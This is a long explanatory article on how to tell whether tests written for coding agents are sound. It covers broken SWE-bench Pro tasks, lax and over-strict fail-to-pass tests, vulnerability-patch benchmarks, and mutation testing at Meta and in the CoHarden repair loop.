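OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 731 public tasks, both starting from 286 that an automatic filter had flagged. In the first, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

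The main problem in some of these tasks was tests that check too little. The agents put such tasks at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers put them at 9.4%. Excluding them leaves about 23% to 25% of the benchmark, mostly tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

Other audits came to similar figures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a full audit of the same benchmark that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the maintainers had chosen.

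*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks in the set and repaired or removed 480, although about half of those needed changes only in the grading software or the test environment. In 156 tasks, or 21% of the set, the main problem was that the tests required something the instruction left out or contradicted. One of these tasks concerned Vuls, a scanner for security flaws. The instruction told the agent to fall back on a folder's name, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference fix removed the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention.

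Dan and colleagues usually dealt with such cases by changing the instruction. In the Vuls task, they added a statement that the ending must be removed, so the unchanged test checked only what the instruction required. They discarded a task if its test checked how the developers had happened to write the fix, since stating that in the instruction would have given away the solution.

OpenAI offers a plausible reason why these faults are so common. Developers write the tests in a pull request "to validate a specific change", which is all the tests need to do in ordinary work. Developers don't plan to run them on someone else's solution to the same problem.

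### Requiring a pass on a correct version

The obvious remedy for a test that checks the wrong property is to require it to pass on a version known to be correct, as well as fail on the buggy one. T4 and T5 both fail on the correct version, and so do the tests with the misspelt name and the missing square brackets, even if the agent has altered its own patch to make them pass.

A second gate also allows a rejected test to go back to its author for another attempt. Rajan later applied the method to recorded runs that had served as training data for a coding agent. In 324 of those runs, reviewing models had classified the fix as wrong even though the project's tests accepted it. For 290 of them, or 90%, the system eventually produced a test that passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong one.

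The software that runs the second gate has to detect its own errors. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch fitted the code, silently dropped the rest and ran the tests on the result. A test that fails on a partly applied reference fix may still be good. Rajan recommends stopping with an error if a patch doesn't apply in full, and counting a test as failed if it crashes or never runs.

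#### One correct version may not be enough

The Pyreverse test passes both gates, as do the other developer-written tests that OpenAI found too strict. A pass on one correct version shows only that the test accepts that version. The test may still reject other correct versions that use different names, messages or formats.

Finding a test that fits only the reference fix requires running it on a second correct solution, preferably written by someone who has never seen the first. When Dan and colleagues edited instructions during their engineers' review, they gave the new text to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the held-out tests. This work is slow, and the whole review took their 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. In the finished benchmark, the reference fix passes and an empty patch fails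 on every task, so every task meets both gates.

The reference fix can also be wrong. Rajan examined training runs and found 15 in which the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A test that matches the issue might fail on such a reference fix, and the second gate would then reject the test. A model wrote the issues in that collection, so this mismatch may be rarer when people write them. Still, a test that fails on the reference fix is worth checking before anyone deletes it.

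### When nobody has a correct version

LogicStar, an automated bug-fixing company, notes that any repair benchmark with a known solution can also be used as a benchmark for writing tests. A team with a new bug has no known solution and must find a substitute.

Sometimes a partial substitute exists. If the bug is a regression, an older release may behave correctly, and the test should pass on it. A second implementation can also serve. Python's standard library has a median function, so anyone can run T4 against it and see T4 fail.

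Otherwise the expected value has to come from outside the code, such as from a written specification or an example of the desired output in the issue. A team could require the agent to record, next to each assertion, the sentence that justifies the expected value. Dan and colleagues' engineers similarly cited the file and line behind each decision about a suspected flaw. The agent can quote the documentation for T3, but it has nothing to quote for T4, and an honest search for a source would probably reveal the mistake.

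A human reviewer can then focus on the expected value. Deciding whether the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should be 2 takes a few seconds, far less than reading a patch. Real tests are seldom this simple, and OpenAI found flaws in problems that three experts had already reviewed. It probably helps to ask a narrow question, such as whether a correct fix could fail the test.

The last substitute is a set of independent attempts at the repair. *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (2025) describes e-Otter++, a system that writes several candidate tests for an issue and chooses one by running them on imperfect patches. The results can be useful even if every patch is wrong. Suppose five agents work separately on the median bug, and three average the two middle values while two return the lower one.

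| Test | Patches that pass, out of five |
|---|---|
| T2: the result is not 3 | 5 |
| T3: the result equals 2.5 | 3 |
| T4: the result equals 2 | 2 |
| T5: needs a function from its author's patch | 1 |

T5 passes only on the patch it came with, so it probably depends on that patch's details. The other rows are harder to interpret. Choosing the test that most patches pass would select T2, which accepts both right and wrong answers. T3 beats T4 only because most of the agents understood the issue. If four of the five had shared the misreading, T4 would have won, and agents built on the same model are especially likely to share a misreading. When tests disagree on the expected value, the team can still use the disagreement to ask the user who reported the bug whether the answer should be 2 or 2.5.

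## Tests that fail first but accept incorrect fixes

T2 asserts only that median([1, 2, 3, 4]) is not 3. It satisfies every check described so far, including a run on the reference fix, but it also passes on almost any other patch, such as one that makes the function return 2, −7 or a string. It even passes if a patch replaces the function's only line with `pass`, which does nothing in Python, because the function then returns None rather than 3.

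T2 is a lax test, meaning a fail-to-pass test that also accepts incorrect fixes. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every test, since even T3 accepts a function that returns 2.5 for every list. Laxness is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the share of plausible wrong patches that pass. This share also determined the strength of a pass in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

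Developers write lax tests too. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) evaluates patches that each delete a single statement from a buggy program in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with tests that expose each bug. Such a patch is usually nonsense, but it can still make the project's whole test suite pass. Repair tools that search through many small edits find these deletions surprisingly often.

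### Three tests for one SymPy bug

A reported bug made SymPy leave out the brackets around a denominator of the form 1/X when printing a formula as text. It printed a/(1/b), which equals a × b, as a/1/b, which means a/b when read from left to right.

The reference fix widens a type check in the printing code so that it recognises these denominators. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares it with a wrong fix that simplifies the formula before printing it. The awkward denominator then disappears from the reported example, but the faulty type check is still there for other formulas to run into. Three tests treat the two fixes differently:

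| What the test asserts | Buggy version | Reference fix | Wrong fix | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exact printed text for two formulas | fails | passes | fails | rigorous |
| the printed text differs from the known bad text | fails | passes | passes | lax |
| the printed text equals the simplified formula | fails | fails | passes | wrong-property |

The rows correspond to T3, T2 and T4. Running the tests on the buggy version doesn't distinguish them, and running them on the reference fix exposes only T4. Distinguishing the rigorous test from the lax one requires running them on an incorrect fix.

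The lax test looks reasonable. It checks that SymPy no longer prints the bad text from the bug report, which is roughly what people expect a regression test to do. It is also the easiest test to write, because bug reports usually quote the wrong output but may not give the right one.

### How wrong fixes get through

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes four common ways for a wrong fix to pass a fail-to-pass test. Each has a counterpart in the median function:

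| What the patch does | Example | A test that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| hides the symptom | catches the error that an empty list causes and returns 0 | median([]) does not crash |
| fixes part of the problem | averages the two middle values only if they are integers | T3 |
| intercepts the tested input | returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and otherwise runs the old code | T3 |
| substitutes a similar operation | returns the lower middle value | T2 |

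(Python's own median function raises an error for an empty list, since there is no median to return.)

A stricter assertion would catch the first and last of these patches. Catching the other two would require a second input, because T3 already checks for the exact correct value. A test can therefore accept an incorrect fix because its assertion is too weak or because it covers too few inputs.

An agent can write any of these patches in good faith. It may trace the reported example to one faulty line, fix that line and miss the same mistake elsewhere. Its test, built from the same example, then passes.

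### Giving lax tests to a repair agent

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* also measures whether lax tests help an agent fix a bug. The experiment used tests that LogicStar, e-Otter++, AssertFlip and OpenHands had already written for SWT-Bench issues. A single repair agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, attempted each issue without a test and then again with each available test as guidance. This gave 1,104 issue-test pairs in which the test was fail-to-pass and 474 in which it was not.

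To sort the 1,104 tests, the researchers had a language model write 280 deliberately flawed variants of the reference fix for each issue. They ran every variant against both the generated test and the developers' test, and calculated the share that the generated test accepted and the developers' test rejected. They called tests below the median share of 20.2% rigorous and the rest lax. Splitting at the median makes the two groups equal in size, so the experiment doesn't show that half of all generated tests are lax in any absolute sense.

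| Test given to the agent | Pairs | Solved without the test | Solved with the test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Not fail-to-pass | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

The rigorous half of the fail-to-pass tests accounts for the whole average gain of 4.3 points, so knowing that a test is fail-to-pass isn't enough to tell whether it helps. This makes sense if the agent could already tell from the issue that the old output was wrong, because T2 would then add nothing to what it knew, while T3 would supply the right answer.

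The lax group's 0.0-point gain depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff. With a cutoff of 5% instead of 20.2%, the lax group grows to 789 tests and gains 2.5 points. Rigorous tests helped more at every cutoff reported between 5% and 50%, by 5.6 to 8.5 points, and the gap was widest at the median.

Rigorous tests also did better than lax ones for each of the four systems. The gain was 13.8 points for LogicStar and between 4.9 and 6.4 points for the others. AssertFlip had the highest share of lax tests (61%, against 43% to 52% for the other three), as one would expect from a tool that turns "the result equals 3" into "the result is not 3".

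The loss of 3.6 points is less certain. The published figures for the four systems add up to a loss of about 5.5 points, and the agent did 0.7 points better with the tests OpenHands wrote. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes this group as tests that reject the reference fix, but the group includes every test that was not fail-to-pass, so some may have passed on the buggy version. A loss is still plausible, because an agent that trusts T4 will change a correct function until it returns 2.

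A team with a new bug can't sort its tests this way, because it doesn't have the reference fix used to make the flawed variants or the developers' test used to judge them. Any practical method of making lax tests stricter has to work without either.

#### A valid test beside a wrong fix

Lax tests also turn up when one agent writes both the test and the fix. The fix was wrong in 166 of the 433 joint runs described earlier, and in 80 of those 166 (48%) the agent had written a valid fail-to-pass test. According to *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, the agent stopped in these 80 runs after seeing its test pass on its own wrong fix.

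A gate that required the test to fail on the buggy version and pass on the candidate fix would have accepted these fixes, even if it also ran the test on the reference fix. Lax tests may not explain all 80 cases. Some of the fixes may have repaired the reported bug but broken something else, which a test of the reported bug wouldn't be expected to detect.

### One test, many patches

The flawed variants in that experiment came from a model instructed to get the fix wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, instead used patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. They collected 82,579 different patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages, an average of 133 per task. They reran each benchmark's official tests on every patch and labelled 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect.

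An agent gets the issue and the buggy version and writes a set of tests. Lu and colleagues then run those tests on the buggy version, the reference fix and every patch in the collection, and compute four rates:

- *Reference reproduction* is the share of tasks on which the tests fail on the buggy version and pass on the reference fix.
- *Rejection* is the share of a task's incorrect patches on which the tests fail, averaged over all tasks.
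- *Acceptance* is the share of a task's correct patches on which the tests pass, averaged in the same way.
- *Joint validation* is the share of tasks on which the tests reproduce the reference result and also judge every single patch correctly.

If a run times out or breaks down for some other reason, it counts as neither a rejection nor an acceptance. Lu and colleagues compared twelve combinations of model and agent software. These four had the highest joint validation rates among the eight they tabulate:

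| Model | Reference reproduction | Rejection | Acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6-sol wrote valid fail-to-pass tests for 367 tasks, but its tests classified every patch correctly on only 57. The 95% confidence interval for its joint rate runs from 6.95% to 11.47%, and its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant.

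Joint validation is a very strict standard because a test must judge every patch for a task correctly. An average task has 133 patches, so a test that judged each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right only about 26% of the time. The 9.21% therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten tests are useless. The separate rates for rejection and acceptance are more helpful to someone running a gate.

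#### Too strict as often as too lax

By those rates, the tests from GPT-5.6-sol look strict. They accepted at most 11.43% of incorrect patches, but they also failed to accept about half of the correct ones, so requiring patches to pass them would block a lot of correct work.

However, the averages overstate how strict tests are once they have passed a fail-first check, because they cover all 619 tasks, including the 41% on which GPT-5.6-sol did not write a valid fail-to-pass test. A test that fails on every patch, as T4 would if no patch returned 2, scores 100% for rejection and 0% for acceptance.

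The results for the three sources of tasks showed the same pattern. On the 167 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol reproduced the reference result 87% of the time, and its tests rejected 83% of incorrect patches and accepted 79% of correct ones. On the 110 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer assignments, it reproduced the result only 38% of the time, but its tests rejected 97% of incorrect patches and accepted 34% of correct ones. The sources also differ in their issues and patches, so the comparison is only suggestive.

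The Multilingual figures are probably the best available replacement for the invented rates in the earlier calculation. If 79% of correct patches and 17% of incorrect ones pass, and the prior is still 0.6, a pass raises the probability that a patch is correct to about 0.87 instead of 0.78. This calculation applies an average over tasks to each test, but individual tests vary a great deal.

Even GPT-5.6-sol's strict tests rejected every incorrect patch on only 47.66% of the tasks. On the rest, at least one incorrect patch passed or produced no usable result.

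#### The Caddy test

One of GPT-5.6-sol's tests was both too lax and too strict. The web server Caddy has a `default_bind` setting that lists the network addresses it should listen on. A user reported that Caddy would not start if the list contained more than one address, because it stopped reading its configuration at the second one.

The test failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference fix. It checked Caddy's resulting addresses but not their order, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for its wrong order. It also passed only if an empty `default_bind` caused an error, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. Across all the patches for this task, it rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

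The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses either. It is debatable whether the first patch is wrong or only differs from what the developers happened to test. Lu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their labels record whether a patch passes the official tests, which doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

Wu and colleagues point out that the labels can be wrong in both directions. If the official tests miss a fault, a wrong patch is labelled correct, and a generated test that catches the fault loses marks. A valid patch can also be labelled incorrect because the official tests are too narrow, and a generated test then gains marks for rejecting it. They describe an audit that found the first error in 68 (8%) of 877 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that those 68 patches were functionally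 incorrect.

More than half of the 619 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI considers about 30% of that benchmark broken. Lu and colleagues tried to remove broken tasks beforehand. They had a language model grade each task's official tests, which left 461 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and reviewed the outcomes by hand. They then dropped tasks whose bugs a panel of agents could consistently reproduce. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than average, and the rates would probably be better on everyday bugs.

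#### Training on better tests

Lu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing examples for training a small model to write tests. One kept recordings of test writing that had produced valid fail-to-pass tests. The other chose the same number of recordings from the same pool, based on how well their tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones.

The second choice produced a better test writer. Its tests rejected every incorrect patch on 25.7% of tasks, compared with 13.7% for the model trained on fail-to-pass examples, and acceptance of correct patches rose from 44.0% to 50.3%. The model's own repairs improved much less, from 69.5% to 70.2% of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues did not test the difference between the two models for statistical significance, so the small gain in repairs could be due to chance.

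### Filtering patches in 2024

Using fail-first tests to choose among patches predates these measurements. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, kept only patches that made one of the agent's own failing tests pass. This doubled precision, the share of kept patches that were correct.

Wu and colleagues report that precision rose to 47.8%, but recall, the share of all correct patches that survived the filter, was only 20%. If precision doubled, about 24% of the patches were correct before filtering. Out of 1,000 patches, the filter would then have kept about 100, of which 48 were correct and 52 wrong, and discarded 192 correct ones.

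Over half of the accepted patches were therefore wrong, even though each had made a failing test pass. The low recall probably has more to do with the agents of 2024 than with the method. If an agent could not write a failing test for an issue, the filter rejected its patch, no matter how good it was. Such a filter suits a system that generates many patches for each issue and can tolerate losing most of the good ones, but it would work poorly for an agent that submits only one.

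### When the failing test is an attack

Security engineers also use a kind of fail-first test. Vulnerability reports often include a proof of concept, which is an input or short program that demonstrates the attack, for example by crashing the software. The attack succeeds on the vulnerable version, and engineers expect it to stop working after the repair. As an acceptance criterion, this test closely resembles T2 because it establishes only that one bad thing no longer happens.

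Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much such a criterion misses. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with a demonstration of the attack, the project's older tests and a new test that the developers added with their fix. The agent's patch had to withstand ten runs of each demonstration, in case the crash was intermittent.

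| Model | Stops the attack | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new test | Stops the attack but fails the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% of patches that stop it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 nearly solved the collection when judged by the attacks alone, but about a third of its apparently successful patches failed the developers' new test. Almost every patch passed the older tests, so those tests were little help.

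A bug in PHP's `range` function shows how a patch can end up in that third. The function lists the values between two end points. The call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second argument is an empty array, crashed the interpreter because PHP wrongly treated the arguments as text. The developers corrected how PHP decides the arguments' types. A more defensive patch would leave that logic unchanged and raise an error just before the crash if either argument is not text.

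Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which is valid because PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeric string. The developers' new test makes this call and checks that it returns the expected list. The input is close to the attack, where a hasty fix is most likely to break valid calls.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developers' tests may be incomplete or too narrow, so a patch that fails one is not necessarily wrong. They chose only bugs for which the developers had written a meaningful new test, which favours well-maintained projects.

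#### Showing the agent the attack

Le and colleagues tried giving the agent the demonstration while it worked. On the 62 Go bugs, where the demonstrations are short, readable programs, the number of Sonnet 4.0 patches that stopped the attack rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' new test rose only from 26 to 30. Seeing the demonstration helped the agent stop the attack far more than it helped the agent meet the developers' standard. Each condition ran only once, so the smaller change could easily be noise.

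For the C and C++ bugs, the demonstrations given to the agent were files that a model can't easily interpret. Adding them changed neither figure.

A repair can also be so strict that it blocks ordinary use. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes its own functional and security tests and keeps repairs that make a failing test pass without breaking a passing one. Of the 291 repairs it kept, 11 made the program worse even though scores on the generated tests improved. Two of these were meant to stop attackers from inserting extra lines into HTTP headers, and did so by rejecting every header value that contains a space. The functional test tried only "en-US", which has no space, so it missed that the program now refused valid values such as "gzip, deflate".

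#### Failing counts, passing leaves the question open

A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, as the earlier calculation showed. Le and colleagues found the same when they tested patches against attacks. Across 734 results from their experiments, only one patch failed to stop the attack but passed the developers' new test.

*Decided or Open?* (2026), which compares repair tools on Defects4J, turns this imbalance into a rule. A test counts only if it passes twice on the developers' fixed version and fails twice in the same way on the buggy one. A candidate patch that then fails the test twice in the same way is wrong, but one that passes remains "unknown" until other evidence shows whether it is correct.

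Some of that evidence comes from tests that two older programs, EvoSuite and Randoop, generate from the developers' fixed version. If such a test passes on the fixed version and fails on the candidate, the candidate is usually wrong. The exceptions are differences that a correct patch might also show, such as the wording of an error message or the order of items in an unordered collection. For the Caddy patch with its addresses in a different order, somebody would have to decide whether the order matters to Caddy's users.

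## Testing the test against many broken versions

Fail-first validation runs a test on only one wrong program, the one that existed when somebody reported the bug. It accepts T2 because that is the only program T2 has to fail on. Mutation testing supplies more wrong programs. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on all of them. These faulty copies are called mutants. A test that passes on the original program "kills" a mutant if it fails on that mutant, and a mutant that no test kills "survives".

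Traditional tools make each mutant by applying one rule-based change to a copy of the code, such as turning a plus into a minus, replacing > with >=, deleting a statement or forcing a condition to be true. Even a short function yields many mutants. In the experiments in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a Python tool called mutmut made about 18 per task on HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises. Every mutant needs its own test run, and in a compiled language its own build, so the method takes far more computing time than a single run on the buggy version.

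To kill a mutant, a test must run the altered line, use an input that makes the altered line behave differently, and check a value that the alteration affects. T1 runs the faulty line of the buggy median function and gets 3 instead of 2.5, but it accepts any number, so it still passes.

### A score for the median tests

Here is a correct repair of the function:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
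    mid = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[mid]
    return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
```

The table shows five mutants of it and the results of running three tests on each. The third test is the pass-to-pass test, which checks that median([1, 2, 3]) equals 2.

| Mutant | T2: not 3 | T3: equals 2.5 | median([1, 2, 3]) equals 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns the upper middle value for even lists | killed | killed | survives |
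| subtracts the middle values instead of adding them | survives | killed | survives |
| averages two middle positions for odd lists as well | survives | survives | killed |
| does not sort the list | survives | survives | survives |
| checks for a remainder `>= 1` instead of `== 1` | survives | survives | survives |

The first mutant is the original bug, so fail-first validation amounts to filling in only the first row. T2 and T3 look equally good on that row but differ on the second.

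The last mutant is different in kind. Dividing a length by 2 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so "at least 1" and "equal to 1" mean the same thing here, and no test could ever kill this mutant. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that really behave differently

Four mutants count toward the score. T2 kills one of them (25%), T3 kills two (50%), and T3 and the pass-to-pass test together kill three (75%). The unsorted mutant survives because the lists in both tests are already sorted. If the programmer changes the third test to median([3, 1, 2]), the unsorted mutant returns 1 and the mutant that averages odd lists returns 1.5, instead of the correct 2, so the two tests together score 100%.

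### Breaking the code on purpose

The test on [1, 2, 3] passes on the buggy version, as every pass-to-pass test must, so fail-first validation can't show that the test is able to fail. This gap affects most of the tests that grade agents, since pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench, and the benchmark's construction doesn't require a pass-to-pass test to fail on any version of the code.

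After the repair, the programmer can fill this gap by deliberately breaking the behaviour that the test checks, running the test to see it fail, and then restoring the code. For the median function, the natural break is to average two positions for odd lists too. An agent fixing the bug could easily make the same mistake by replacing the old line with an average, forgetting that the old line was correct for odd lists. With that patch, T3 would pass but the test on [1, 2, 3] would fail.

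The break has to be specific. If the programmer empties the whole function, it returns None and even T1 fails, which shows only that T1 isn't vacuous. It is also safer to make the break in a disposable copy of the project, so that an agent can't submit it by accident.

### Two assumptions from the 1970s

The two tests that score 100% still accept a patch that averages the middle values only if they are integers, because no mutant in the table had that fault. A perfect score is reassuring only if the mutants are good substitutes for the mistakes people make.

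The classic argument that they are goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, a paper that also presented what Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, calls the first full mutation testing system, for the language Fortran. It rests on two assumptions:

- The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one.
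- The *coupling effect* is the tendency of tests that uncover simple errors to uncover much more complex ones too.

The same three researchers and Timothy Budd spelled out the reasoning in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). Suppose a program P gives the right answer on every test, and the tests kill every program close to P that behaves differently from P. By the first assumption, P or some program close to it is correct. Call the correct one Q. P and Q both give the right answer on every test, so no test tells them apart. Since the tests would kill Q if it behaved differently from P, Q must behave exactly as P does, and P is correct.

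This is a much stronger conclusion than a few passing tests normally allow. But far too many programs are close to P for anyone to try them all. The coupling effect lets testers try only those with one small change and hope that the rest would also fail the tests.

Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very restricted kinds of program, but they also found a case where it fails. Suppose two programs each read four yes-or-no conditions. The first acts if conditions 1 and 3 agree, and the second acts if conditions 2 and 4 agree. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to kill every mutant of the first program, but the second program gives the same answers as the first on all eight. If a tester had written the second program by mistake, these tests would not reveal the error.

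The competent programmer hypothesis may also fit coding agents less well than it fits people. Most of the defective attempts that Guo and colleagues examined left out something the issue required. A rule that alters existing lines can't easily reproduce such an omission, because the patch has no line there to alter.

Scores also depend on how the mutants are made. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* had several language models write mutants for the HumanEval exercises. When the models could not see the tests, the tests killed between 68% and 87% of the mutants, depending on the model. More mutants survived when the models could see the tests, because the models could target behavior the tests didn't check. The tests were the same in both cases, so a score of 80% means little without a description of the mutants.

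#### Mutants that nobody can kill

The equivalent mutant of median was easy to recognise, but no method can recognise every equivalent mutant, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs in an ordinary programming language are equivalent. Budd and colleagues show that, for the same reason, no program can automatically generate tests that kill every mutant that behaves differently from the original. If one could, anyone could find out whether a mutant is equivalent by running those tests and seeing whether it survives.

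Someone has to inspect the surviving mutants and decide which reveal a weak test and which are harmless. If they overlook equivalent mutants, the score comes out too low. For decades this labour was one of the main reasons programmers seldom used the method.

### Mutation testing at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, avoids most of that labour by using mutants to write tests instead of grading them. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which works through one class (a self-contained unit of code) at a time:

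1. A language model receives the class, its existing tests and a description of a past privacy bug, and writes a version of the class with a similar bug.
2. The software keeps this mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests. Such a bug could slip into the product today without any test noticing.
3. The model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original.
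4. The model writes a new test, and the software checks that it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. An engineer then reviews the test.

The last check is fail-first validation on an invented bug. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that this check also rules out equivalent mutants, because a mutant that a test has killed can't be equivalent. Equivalent mutants that get past step 3 waste computing time, but engineers never see them.

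Late in 2024, Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 classes of Android code. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as different from the original, and generated 571 tests that each caught one of these mutants. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage. A tool that selects tests only by coverage would have discarded them, although each catches a bug that the existing tests missed.

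Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. The exercise was meant to produce privacy tests, and the engineers judged only 36% of the tests they rated to be relevant to privacy, but they were willing to keep others that covered an awkward special case. The Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, so the overall rate probably reflects each team's habits as well as the quality of the tests.

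Step 3 went wrong at first. When Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand, they found that 93 contained no new code. The model had only added a comment describing a bug, such as a missing check. When the same model then judged whether these mutants differed from the original, it often relied on the comment and wrongly classified them as different. The judge initially caught just 47% of the equivalent mutants. Once the software removed added comments and discarded identical files, this filter and the judge together caught 96%.

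Since September 2025, Meta has also used mutants to look for bugs in changes before engineers merge them. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model read a proposed change, guess what its author intends and list ways that implementing it could go wrong. The model turns each risk into a mutant of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant. The software then runs those tests on the actual change. At least one test failed on 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% for tests that ACH generated without access to the change.

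Such a failure may reveal a bug or a change the engineer intended. Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 failures, and the engineers confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious trouble in production. Each of the 41 tests distinguished the old code from the new but didn't show which was right. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so Meta can accept a success rate of about 20%, but an automatic gate that rejected every such change would not be acceptable.

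### Mutants inside the repair loop

ACH starts from code that already works. An agent in the middle of a repair has only its own unproven fix to mutate. CoHarden, the system from *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* that writes a test before it touches the code, does this in up to five rounds:

1. The agent revises its fix and its test together. It removes the fix to confirm that the test fails, then puts it back to confirm that the test passes.
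2. A language model writes up to 12 mutants of the current fix, three for each of the four common ways in which wrong fixes get past a test, from hiding the symptom to substituting a similar operation.
3. The system runs the new test and the previous round's test on every mutant. It then calculates the share of mutants that the new test accepts and the previous one rejects.
4. If that share exceeds 20%, the test has become laxer. The system goes back to the very first test, keeps the fix and starts another round.
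5. If the share is 20% or less and the agent has made a real change to the test, the loop stops. If the agent left the test as it was, another round follows.

Before each further round, the agent receives a mutant that passed its test. The accompanying message says that the test doesn't distinguish the fix from this incorrect version, and that the fix may overlook the same case as the test.

A new bug has no developers' test, so the previous test is used in its place. This can reveal that a test has got worse, but it can't show that a test is good. Suppose the first test is T2. If the agent replaces it with T3, the new test accepts nothing that T2 rejected, and the loop stops. But the loop would also stop if the agent replaced T2 with "the result is neither 3 nor a piece of text", which also accepts nothing that T2 rejected but is nearly as lax as T2. Of the 433 tasks, 327 stopped after the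 first batch of mutants.

The mutants also come from a fix that may be wrong. If the fix returns the lower middle value, one of its mutants might average the two middle values, which is the correct behaviour. T4 would kill that mutant, and the system would count the kill in T4's favour. Mutation testing treats the unaltered program as correct, so it can expose lax tests but not tests that require the wrong behaviour.

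#### Results and cost

Even so, GPT-5-mini solved more issues with CoHarden than when it wrote a fix and a test in one go, and so did two stronger models:

| Model | Solved without the loop | Solved with CoHarden | Cost per issue without | Cost per issue with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 69.4% | $0.56 | $0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | $4.26 | $6.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.8% | 78.7% | $13.99 | $18.07 |

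Writing the mutants accounted for 9.5% of the cost with GPT-5-mini, or about 8 cents per issue. Most of the extra cost came from the agent's further work.

The largest gain came between the first and second rounds, when the share of solved issues rose from 61.0% to 67.8%. Only 106 tasks were still running by then, so about 29 more of them must have been solved. Later rounds added less than 2 points.

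The mutants' contribution to this is harder to determine. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares CoHarden with an agent that also had five rounds but received only a general request to review and improve its work. That agent solved 63.8%, well below CoHarden's 69.4%, so extra rounds alone don't explain the result. But it had not written its test first. A version of CoHarden that used mutants but also skipped the test-first phase solved 62.4%, no better than the agent given the general request. The mutants seem to help only an agent that already has an independent test, but nobody tried giving general requests to an agent that had written its test first.

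The feedback also included a checklist with instructions for the agent to look for a deeper cause, search the project for the same mistake elsewhere, and compare its output with the issue. Some of the improvement may come from this advice, which a team could give an agent without making any mutants.

### Wrong fixes that agents really wrote

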